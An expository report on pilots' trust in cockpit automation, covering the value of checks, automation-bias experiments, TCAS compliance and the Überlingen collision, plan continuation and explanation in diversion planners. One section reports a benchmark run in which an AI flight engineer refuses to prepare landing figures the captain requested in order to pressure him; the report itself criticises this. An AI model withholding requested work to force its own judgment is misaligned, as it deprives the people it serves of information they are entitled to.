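Whether advice was sound also has to be judged on the information available at the time. If fog had an 80 per cent chance of clearing and didn't, the recommendation to hold may still have been right. Airline records are weak evidence of soundness because they show how the accepted plan turned out but seldom what would have happened under the refused one. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from simulators, where researchers know which advice was wrong because they planted it.

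### When is a check worth the time?

Good calibration helps a pilot decide when to look more closely at a recommendation, even one from a reliable aid, and a short calculation shows how.

Let r be the aid's reliability, meaning the chance that its recommendation is sound. If the recommendation is wrong, a check catches the error with probability d, and catching it saves L, the loss from following the wrong plan. The check costs c whether it finds anything or not. The aid is wrong with probability 1 − r, so on average a check pays when

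d(1 − r)L > c

Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a check catches 60 per cent of its errors, and a wrong plan does harm equivalent to 100 minutes of delay. The check then saves the equivalent of 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes six.

The figure for r has to be the aid's reliability in this kind of situation. An average can mislead in both directions. Suppose that the 95 per cent comes from an aid that is right 99 per cent of the time in settled weather, which covers nine flights in ten, and only 59 per cent of the time near thunderstorms:

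| Situation | Reliability | Value of the check | Two-minute check | Six-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flights together | 0.95 | 3 minutes | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| Settled weather | 0.99 | 0.6 minutes | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Near thunderstorms | 0.59 | 24.6 minutes | Pays | Pays |

A crew that used the average would make the two-minute check on every flight, wasting time on nine flights out of ten. They would also skip the six-minute check near storms, where it is worth four times the time it takes. This example illustrates Lee and See's point about specificity.

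Pilots can't learn the aid's error rate in particular situations from their own experience alone. An aid that is wrong 14 per cent of the time near storms would still give 20 sound recommendations in a row there about once in 20 attempts, so a pilot who has seen such a run can't rule out that error rate. At that rate, the check is worth more than eight minutes. An airline that pools results from hundreds of crews can estimate the rate much better, and could tell pilots in which conditions the aid is weak.

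The value of d depends on which check the crew make. When the aid mistakenly recommended Hanover, d was zero for rereading the aid's own figures but close to one for asking about other traffic. A longer check can therefore be the better choice. With r and L as before, rereading the figures might take one minute and catch one error in ten, which makes it worth only half a minute. A four-minute call to the dispatcher that catches nine errors in ten is worth four and a half minutes.

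Even a highly reliable aid needs checking when a mistake could be disastrous. If a wrong plan counts as 10,000 minutes lost, a six-minute check with the same chance of catching an error is still worthwhile for an aid that is right 999 times in 1,000. The value of c can also rise sharply near the latest decision time for a diversion, when two minutes of checking may use up the fuel that made the diversion possible. It should also include the risk that a check leads the crew to reject a sound plan.

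This multiplication is more useful to the people who write procedures than to a captain flying through turbulence. They can work out in advance which recommendations a pilot should discuss with the dispatcher and which need only a quick check against the map. The weak point is L, which combines delay, fuel and danger in one number. Managers at the same airline may disagree about what that number should be.

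### The engine that was not on fire

The calculation assumes that pilots will check when checking is worth the effort. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this assumption in *Automation Bias* with professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most dials. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking about it. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, the pilot follows an automated message without checking it, or despite other evidence that it is wrong.

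Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting display showed a false message that an engine was on fire. The pilots had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, however, pilots said the message alone would not be enough to establish a fire.

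Checking the other indicators was worthwhile by any plausible estimate, even though fire warnings are usually right and a crew that delays over a real fire may lose the aircraft. The check takes seconds, and shutting down a healthy engine removes thrust that the crew may need later. The gap between the pilots' questionnaire answers and their behaviour is also a reason for caution about surveys, because they knew the right answer and still didn't act on it.

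Aviation Today suggests that pilots may trust the computer out of self-doubt rather than blind faith. A pilot who has not been following events closely may feel behind, and so doubt their own grasp of the situation before they doubt the computer. The magazine also reports an earlier simulation in which crews had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down. Of the crews with an electronic checklist, 75 per cent chose the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper checklist.

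### Do people look and disbelieve, or fail to look?

The clearest figures come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Mosier. The students tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated monitor that told them when to respond. The researchers told this group that the monitor was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

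The monitor failed to prompt a needed response on six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the monitor gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The students relied on the monitor far too much, following about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions while the correct answer was on the same screen. Yet they estimated that its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Their stated trust was therefore too low, and an airline that had asked only for their opinion might have tried to raise it.

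Students who thought the monitor took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. It is less clear how errors varied with the students' estimates of the monitor's reliability, because Skitka's table and commentary seem to contradict each other.

The monitor did help overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 without it. How much the bias matters against that gain depends on whether the few errors are trivial, as they were here, or involve an engine.

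Skitka then examined whether people follow wrong instructions because they dismiss the contrary evidence or because they never look at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and gauges varied from choice to choice. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about a car, also showed no overall bias.

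This suggests that people mostly fail to look at the contrary evidence. The support is indirect, because a student reading a scenario has nothing else to do and pilots don't receive a reliability figure with each message, but it fits the engine-fire trial. If pilots would weigh the contrary evidence sensibly once they saw it, an aid should display that evidence next to the recommendation, so that c falls almost to zero. Whether adding an explanation improves pilots' trust or merely inflates it is a separate question.

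### Accountability, a second pilot and a warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested one natural remedy in the cockpit trials, making pilots accountable for their decisions, and found no significant effect. When they reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 NASA paper, describes the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. Those who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

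That doesn't show that a sense of accountability prevents errors, because careful people may both feel accountable and check more. The experimental manipulation is the stronger evidence, and it failed. Pilots already know that they bear final responsibility, so an airline that reminds them of it tells them nothing new.

Skitka tested whether a second crew member would help, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "verify" to each message made a significant difference. Across all the groups, the average student or pair followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

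The only thing that helped was training that explained the two kinds of error and people's tendency to make them. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training did not reduce omissions. An airline adopting it would need to count how often pilots refused correct instructions afterwards, because pilots who had come to distrust the aid in general would also follow fewer wrong instructions.

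The result for pairs applies only partly to airliners. The student "co-pilots" spent their time on two-digit multiplication as a stand-in for navigation and radio work, and they had none of an airline crew's practice in cross-checking. Professional pilots working in pairs still made these errors in a NASA study, but that study had no lone pilots for comparison.

At best, a second pilot catches errors independently of the first. If each catches 60 per cent of errors, together they catch 84 per cent, which raises the value of checking in the earlier example from 3 minutes to 4.2. If the second pilot only looks at the same recommendation and agrees, the value stays at 3. The gain depends on the second pilot consulting something else, such as the weather radar, before hearing what the first pilot thinks.

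### What West Point cadets can tell us about pilots

Much of this evidence is from the 1990s, and the students and pilots in it had grown up with less software. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is more recent. It compares 236 cadets surveyed in 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public who did the same task in 2022. The members of the public were aged 25 or under and came from nine countries.

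Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

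When the AI was wrong in the five easier rounds, where people could check its answer against the picture, the public switched to its answer in an estimated 18.2 per cent of cases and the cadets in 8.3 per cent. These figures allow for differences in age, sex, background in AI and accuracy in practice rounds. Cadets also switched more often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5 per cent) than for one described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. That was a sensible response to the descriptions, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was as likely to be wrong as the one still in testing.

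Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two groups rejected sound AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Both figures are open to doubt. Kahn and colleagues say these were trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they count 516 for the cadets. But 236 cadets each doing five easy rounds, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and only about half of those should have involved a contradiction.

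The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept the answer was counted as rejecting the advice. The comparison for wrong advice is more reliable, because the people counted there did switch from their own answer to a wrong one.

Even that difference has several possible causes. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but say they can't prove it. Chatbots became common in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who can't tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one has little to lose by taking advice. Adjusting for practice accuracy helps, but that accuracy was measured on only five pictures per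 person.

The experiment offers some hope that people who know their task can resist bad advice about it, but it is weak evidence for anything more about pilots. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a planning aid usually gives its recommendation first. They also had no aircraft to fly and no one to consult, and the design could not test for omission errors. The false engine fire is closer to a pilot's work, and professional training did not protect the pilots who faced it.

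### When two cockpit sources disagree

Pilots sometimes see contrary evidence on another screen without having to look for it. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* reports a survey of 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about such conflicts. The conflicts were most often about weather, and typically arose between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, the tablet where pilots keep charts and other flight information.

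Most pilots trusted the certified system, citing its accuracy and reliability, how recent its information was, and what they knew about the source. In Lee and See's terms, they based their trust on both performance and process. They also mostly acted on the certified system, partly because they trusted it, partly because they were following their training and the rules, and partly because it showed the more hazardous situation.

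This last reason can conflict with the others, since the tablet will sometimes show the storm when the panel shows clear air. Suppose that avoiding the storm adds 11 minutes to the flight and that flying into it would be as bad as a 200-minute delay. Turning away is worthwhile if the chance that the storm is there exceeds 11/200, or 5.5 per cent. A crew who think the tablet is right only one time in ten should still turn when it shows a storm, but they should not rely on it when it shows a clear route. The weight they give a source should therefore depend on what it shows as well as on how reliable it is.

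The cautious reading is harder to identify when both options carry a risk. If one source shows fog at the destination and the other shows fog at the diversion airport, neither holding nor diverting is plainly safer, so the crew have to find out which report is newer or ask someone on the ground.

A planning aid can hide this kind of conflict because it calculates its route from one weather source and may not show which one. If the aid and the tablet use the same feed, a pilot can't check the weather data by comparing the recommended route with the tablet's map, since the two will agree even if the data are wrong. The aid should display the source and age of its weather data next to the route, so that the crew know to compare the data with the aircraft's own radar.

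## Why do pilots refuse sound advice?

A crew can turn down a planning aid's reroute for any reason, and nobody might learn whether it was better than the route they flew. Refusals are easier to study with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), because the rules require crews to follow its instructions and radar shows what each aircraft did in the next few seconds.

### How often crews follow TCAS

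The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review of a collision over Germany, explains how TCAS works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, height and closing speed, and the time left until the two are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a traffic advisory when less than 48 seconds remain. The crew should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds it gives a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A crew that refuses its RA therefore also makes the other crew's manoeuvre less effective.

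The most detailed figures on compliance come from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and judged the pilots' responses by two methods. The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with a published standard. The lenient method allows the pilot five seconds to react and gives credit if the aircraft is changing its vertical speed as fast as could be expected.

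| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method counts a third of crews as doing the opposite of a TCAS instruction, but most of these crews were levelling off late. An aircraft climbing at over 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS announces "level off" may still be climbing eight seconds later, which the strict method counts as an opposite response. Among climbing aircraft told to level off, the share of opposite responses fell from 42 per cent at eight seconds to 14 per cent at sixteen.

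Even by the lenient method, crews followed instructions to climb or descend in only 31 per cent of cases and did not respond at all in 23 per cent. In one encounter, a crew did not respond to "climb", and the two aircraft passed less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and 24 feet apart vertically.

Pilots report following advisories much more often than radar data show. In *TCAS RA Survey*, crews reported not following about 11 per cent of advisories. Part of the gap probably comes from pilots who responded late or weakly but counted themselves as complying. Unlike radar data, the survey also includes pilots' reasons. In 45 per cent of the cases where pilots did not follow the advisory, they said they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In another 15 per cent, the advisory ended before they could respond.

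Seeing the other aircraft can't fully explain why pilots refuse advisories, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where aircraft close so fast that pilots are less likely to see each other in time. The rules may also have encouraged refusals. NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association, reported an estimate that US crews complied with 65 to 70 per cent of advisories that required a manoeuvre. It noted that US guidance allowed pilots to disregard an advisory if they had definitely seen the other aircraft, whereas the international standard allowed this only if the manoeuvre would endanger their own aircraft. EASA has warned that crews could interpret some manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory because of what they see.

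### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through.

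The two crews received traffic advisories 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet, and its captain ordered the descent. Then TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. A co-pilot in the Tupolev who had no assigned duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction to descend, then said the Boeing was on the right when it was coming from the left. TCAS told the Tupolev to increase its climb, and the co-pilot spoke up again. Five seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

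The Tupolev's crew had a reason to refuse, because their manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an addition. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, though it also told pilots to follow TCAS against a controller's instruction. The Boeing's airline had trained its crews to follow TCAS first. Both crews did what they had learned, and either policy would have kept the aircraft apart if both airlines had used it.

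TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction, but it had coordinated the two manoeuvres, which mattered more than having a radar picture of the whole area. That picture also made the controller seem the better-informed adviser, but he did not know which advisories TCAS had issued to either crew, and he was at the other screen when the Boeing's crew reported their descent.

A similar conflict had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS instruction. The crews could see each other's aircraft but still came so close that the 747 had to dive under the DC-10, and the dive seriously injured nine people. This is good evidence that being able to see the other aircraft doesn't justify refusing a TCAS instruction,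 because the pilot still doesn't know which instruction the other crew has received.

ICAO changed its procedures from November 2003 to stress following the advisory. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to respond immediately unless this would jeopardise the aircraft, and to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. (ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS.) *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, adds ICAO's rule against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory. Crews close to their maximum altitude sometimes worry that the aircraft can't climb as instructed, and OPSGROUP advises them to do what they can, even if they only hold their level.

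The rule settles which adviser wins, but it has not made compliance reliable, as the European radar figures from long after 2003 show. Nor are advisories becoming a thing of the past: FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator, says that reports of them have been more frequent since 2022. (Some aircraft can now fly the manoeuvre automatically, which removes the delay but not the pilot's ability to intervene.)

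### When most alerts are false

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is a real threat, and that the system detects 99 per cent of threats and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters:

- 100 are threats, and the system warns of 99 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the system gives a false alarm in 999 of them.

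The crews hear 1,098 alerts, of which only 99, or about 9 per cent, are real, even though the system's designer can truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate. After a pilot has heard ten alerts, there is about a 39 per cent chance that all of them were false. A pilot with that experience learns to wait a few seconds, because waiting would never have done any harm.

These are not TCAS's own error rates. Michalski and Drozdowski's recordings contain roughly one advisory per 7,000 flight hours, or one about every nine years for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. Few pilots see enough advisories to learn a false-alarm rate. But about two-thirds of the advisories were to level off, and TCAS typically gives these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its cleared altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The crew already planned to stop there. TCAS doesn't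 have this information, so an advisory that is correct on the data it has can look like a false alarm from the cockpit. Pilots are widely believed to delay levelling off until they reach their cleared altitude, which would fit the late responses on radar.

Whether to wait depends on what the crew would lose by delaying. If the aid recommends going north of the storms and the crew take two minutes to look at the next radar picture, they may add a minute or two to the flight, but the northern route will probably still be open. Since the aid could be wrong, waiting until the latest decision time is a sensible way to check its advice.

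An escape manoeuvre loses its value much faster. If an aircraft in level flight is 35 seconds from the closest point of approach, the pilot is expected to react within five seconds, and the aircraft takes about three more to reach a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. A pilot who reacts on time gains about 710 feet by the closest point. Waiting ten seconds longer reduces the gain to 460 feet, and waiting twenty reduces it to 210. By the time the pilot can tell whether the threat is real, it is probably too late to act on it.

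A 9 per cent chance of a real threat is more than enough to justify acting, because an unnecessary climb does far less harm than a collision. For the same reason, a crew should turn away from a storm even if it appears only on a tablet app they doubt. Waiting is therefore reasonable when an aid suggests a plan, but dangerous when it calls for an escape manoeuvre. An aid that uses the same chime for "a faster route is available" and "climb now" encourages pilots to wait in both cases.

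### Pressing on with the plan

Crews also refuse advice from their own procedures. On an approach to land, the aircraft should be at the right speed, on the right path and set up for landing by a fixed height, often 1,000 feet above the ground. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and most airlines require the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The non-profit Flight Safety Foundation estimated in its 2017 report on go-around decisions that crews do this in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

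Researchers call this plan continuation, which means sticking with the original plan after conditions have changed enough to justify another. The tendency seems to be stronger when pilots are close to their goal or following other aircraft. In a 1999 study of thunderstorms around Dallas–Fort Worth airport, Rhoda and Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that airline crews were more likely to fly into storms when they were following another aircraft or running late. Neither circumstance affects the strength of a storm, although the safe passage of the aircraft ahead is some evidence of what conditions were like a few minutes earlier.

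Pilots can learn from experience to continue unstable approaches, just as they can learn from false alarms to wait. Suppose that one unstable approach in 2,000 ends in an accident. A pilot who continues 20 of them in a career has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding an accident and remembering 20 successful landings. An airline whose crews continue 10,000 of them should expect five accidents. The pilot's confidence is understandable, but the airline is still right to require a go-around if the drawbacks are small enough.

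Some of those 97 per cent may have been sensible choices. A crew that is slightly fast at 1,000 feet and slowing down may be stable by 800, and going around has its own risks, including a low-altitude manoeuvre that crews seldom fly and less fuel for the second attempt. Crews rarely follow the rule, but the 3 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the others would have been safer going around.

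### What this means for an aid that advises an abort

A cockpit voice that said "go around" on every unstable approach would mostly give crews a second instruction to ignore, unless they first believed in the limit that triggered it. Suppose the earlier warning system, which detected 99 of 100 threats with 999 false alarms, were made less sensitive, so that it detected 90 with 100 false alarms. Almost half its alerts would then be real. If crews obeyed 60 per cent of the old alerts and 95 per cent of the new ones, they would act on about 86 threats instead of 59, even though the system would miss nine more. These compliance figures are invented, and an airline would have to measure its own, but a designer who counted only missed threats would overlook the possible gain.

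The crew should also agree on the limit before they are busy. If they have said aloud during the briefing that they will go around unless the speed is below 150 knots by 500 feet, the aid only has to announce that the aircraft has reached 500 feet at 162 knots, and the crew can carry out the decision they already made. If the aid unexpectedly announces "abort" instead, they have to make a new decision when the runway is in view and continuing takes no effort.

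Aborting a landing is easier when the crew know what comes next. An aid could have the missed-approach path loaded and show the fuel for one more attempt, then the latest time to leave for another airport. If a flight has already held for 40 minutes because of a storm, the aid might show that a go-around still leaves enough fuel to divert, which removes one reason for forcing the landing. If a go-around wouldn't leave enough fuel, the aid should have warned the crew much earlier.

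The Tupolev's crew heard "climb" from TCAS and from a colleague and understood it, but they believed that someone else had priority. Repeating the command more loudly would do little to correct that belief. Airlines have to settle such priorities in advance, because no display can do so in half a minute.

### Good and bad reasons to refuse

A planning aid does not have TCAS's special status, and a pilot will sometimes be right to turn it down. The same kind of reason can be good or bad, depending on the circumstances:

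| Reason | A good reason when | A bad reason when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the aid lacks | The crew know that other flights are filling the recommended airport | The aid has already counted the fact, or can measure it better |
| Company needs | Two airports are equally safe and only one has a relief crew | The schedule is the argument for holding past the latest decision time |
| A different weighing of risk | The captain accepts the aid's odds but wants a larger fuel margin | The crew accept less margin because they have already waited 40 minutes |
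| Earlier false alarms | The crew have time to check this alert, and do | The earlier alarms take the place of a check |

Crews' bad reasons for continuing often depend on what has already happened on the flight. Imagining that a fresh crew has just taken over, with the same fuel and weather, can expose these reasons. If the fresh crew would divert, the 40 minutes already spent holding are not a reason to stay. If they would also refuse to divert because of something they know about the airport, the original crew's refusal is still reasonable.

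Refusals also differ in how much harm a mistake could do. A captain who rejects "hold" and diverts early may waste an hour, but one who rejects "divert" and keeps holding may run out of options, as in the earlier hold-or-divert calculation. An aid could accept a rejection of "hold" without comment and prompt for a reason only when the captain rejects "divert". It should then use the answer rather than just repeat its recommendation. If the captain enters "airport full", for example, the aid can remove that airport and rank the rest.

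### An AI flight engineer and a scripted captain

AI systems can already act as the adviser in this kind of disagreement. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on 240 teamwork tasks. One task comes from an accident in December 1978, when a DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, then ran out of fuel and crashed. US investigators blamed the captain for not responding to his crew's warnings about fuel, but also found that the other two in the cockpit had not made the danger clear enough.

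In the test, the AI model plays the flight engineer, and the captain wants fifteen more minutes to prepare the cabin. The captain's replies come from a branching script of fixed lines. Other AI models label each of the engineer's messages, and the program uses those labels to select the captain's next line. In his first three lines, he keeps to his plan whatever the engineer says. In his fourth or fifth, he gives way if the engineer has called for the approach to start by 18:00 and has also taken his worry about the cabin into account.

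Wu and colleagues print one run that passed and one that failed. When the fuel-pump lights began to blink, Claude Fable 5.1 told the captain that he had 5,000 pounds of usable fuel and was burning 220 pounds a minute. It recommended starting the approach at once and giving the cabin crew no more than ten minutes. When he asked for fifteen more minutes, it refused to prepare landing figures for that plan and told him the engines would stop before touchdown, and he started the approach in time.

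DeepSeek V4 Pro classified the blinking lights as normal and at first estimated fuel consumption at less than a seventh of the true rate. After the correct figure appeared, it calculated that ten minutes to touchdown would use 2,200 pounds and leave 2,800, but it omitted the captain's fifteen minutes. At 220 pounds a minute, the full twenty-five minutes would use 5,500 pounds, more than the aircraft had. The model kept adjusting the landing figures but never advised the captain to start the approach by the deadline, and an engine failed for lack of fuel.

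The benchmark has 30 tasks in which a senior colleague becomes absorbed in a minor problem as a deadline approaches. On the tasks each model could solve alone, GPT-6 Astra passed 94 per cent of its test runs, Claude Fable 5.1 85 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 48 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 22 per cent. Across these tasks and four other types, 63 to 88 per cent of failures came after the model had recognised the problem. The crew of the real DC-8 also noticed that fuel was low, but the aircraft still crashed.

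The test measures whether an AI adviser will speak up clearly and in time. It can't show how often a human captain would listen, because the test captain's responses are scripted, including which words change his mind. Giving the fuel in minutes, naming a deadline and addressing the captain's worry all seem sensible, but a real captain might give way at the first warning or switch the adviser off at the third.

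Fable's refusal to prepare the landing figures is also a doubtful model for a cockpit aid. Withholding them put pressure on the captain, and a captain with a good reason for the delay would have lost useful information. The aid could instead have calculated his plan as he asked and shown him that the tanks would run dry about two minutes before touchdown.

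## Do explanations help pilots judge advice?

A planning aid that recommends one airport over another can also show the crew how it reached its answer. Researchers call this transparency. It covers several kinds of information, each of which helps a crew catch different mistakes.

Suppose that storms have closed the destination. Airport A is 12 minutes nearer than airport B, but the aid recommends B. It could add any of the following:

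| What the aid shows | Example | What the crew can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The factors considered | "Weather, runway, fuel, time. Other diverting traffic not included." | Notice what is missing |
| The reason for the choice | "Crosswind at A is 34 knots; the limit is 30." | Check that figure |
| Its confidence | "B proves the better choice in 7 of 10 cases like this." | Decide how much checking to do |
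| What would change the answer | "A ranks first if its crosswind drops to 30 knots." | Know what to watch |

If a controller has just reported a crosswind of 22 knots at A, the crew can see that the aid's reason is out of date. But advice can be bad even when the reason given for it is accurate. An aid could have given true reasons for choosing Hanover when Hamburg closed, and the crew would have needed a list of the factors it considered to see that it had ignored other diverting traffic.

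### A planner that sometimes lacked the facts

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner ranks runways by estimated risk. Earlier simulator tests gave NASA a reason to add explanations to it. Many pilots in those tests preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind, and those who chose poorly for this reason tended to crash. They might have chosen differently if the display had shown them the risk.

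Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, gave 12 airline pilots six diversion problems on slides. Each problem came with a list of possible diversions in random order. The pilots rated the safety of each one and then ranked their top five. They worked through two problems with each of three versions of the planner:

- **No explanation.** The pilots saw the route, weather, runway and airport facilities.
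- **A number.** The planner added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt.
- **A number and reasons.** It also rated the route, approach and runway separately, with a short reason for each, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing.

In three of the six problems, the pilots had a fact that the planner lacked: a passenger was ill, a windscreen had shattered or the cabin had lost pressure. The planner also didn't account for hospitals or maintenance at the airports. The airport it ranked safest could therefore be a poor choice, and a pilot using the planner well should have disagreed with its ranking.

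Pilots reported more trust in the planner when it explained more, although only the difference between no explanation and the fullest explanation was statistically reliable. They filled in the trust questionnaire after each pair of problems, and a pair could include one problem where the planner deserved trust and one where it deserved less, so the scores can't show whether pilots adjusted their trust to match. After each problem, pilots also rated their confidence that the diversions on offer were appropriate, and their confidence was no lower when the planner lacked a relevant fact.

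The rankings are more informative. In the table, 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Average match between rankings | No explanation | Number | Number and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner, when the planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot and planner, when it lacked one | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pilot and the pilots' typical ranking, when the planner lacked a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

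The first row shows the effect a designer would want, with pilots agreeing more with the planner when it was well informed. The other two rows are less welcome because, when the planner lacked a fact, pilots who saw its reasons ranked the airports more as it did and less as their colleagues did. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing.

None of these changes was statistically reliable, and differences between the problems may have produced some of them by chance. The "typical ranking" also comes from the same 12 pilots, so it isn't an independent standard. The result is worrying enough to justify a larger experiment, but too weak to show that reasons mislead pilots.

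All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons. One said it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". That may well be true, but pilots can't easily report cases where a good explanation stopped them from looking for something.

### What a risk figure does to checking

Sadler and colleagues tested the same three levels of explanation in a more realistic setting, using the planner's successor, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and chose airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. Each pilot handled 36 diversions. For half the aircraft, the best option had at least an 80 per cent chance of a successful first landing. For the rest, the best option's chance was between 40 and 65 per cent.

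Trust rose again, and checking fell. Without an explanation, pilots looked at the airport's weather broadcast or approach charts for 62 to 65 per cent of the recommendations. With the number, or the number and reasons, they did so for 28 to 44 per cent. Pilots could also ask the planner about other airports:

| Share of diversions in which pilots looked at other airports | No explanation | Number | Number and reasons |
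|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Adding reasons to a stated probability made almost no difference to how much pilots checked the advice. Pilots who saw only "There is a 92% chance" were about as reassured as those who also saw the reasons.

This is a sensible way to divide limited time if the number is right, because it leaves more time for the aircraft in trouble. But the planner calculates the number from the same data as the recommendation, so one wrong figure can make both wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 low-risk recommendations use an outdated weather report, and that any pilot who looks at the current broadcast will notice. At roughly the rates in the experiment, pilots would catch about 12 of the 20 errors without the number and six with it. With the number, they would also make 310 fewer checks. If a check takes two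 minutes, the number saves about 620 minutes but lets six more errors through, so it wastes more time than it saves if each missed error wastes more than about 100 minutes.

The experiment could not reveal such a drawback because it included no bad advice. Every recommendation was the best option available according to the planner's own risk model. The paper's summary reports that agreement with the planner rose with explanation, but the statistical test found no significant effect. Agreement was already high, between 73 and 95 per cent, so it had little room to rise.

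### When more agreement is worth having

Even a clear rise in agreement would have been hard to interpret. Take again an aid that gives 90 sound recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Accepting a sound one saves ten minutes, and accepting a wrong one loses 60. Two designers each add an explanation:

| | Sound advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Total accepted | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
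| No explanation | 72 | 5 | 77 | 420 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 85 | 2 | 87 | 730 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 79 | 8 | 87 | 310 |

Both explanations raise agreement by the same amount, but the second leaves the airline worse off than no explanation would. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations only if their experiment includes wrong advice.

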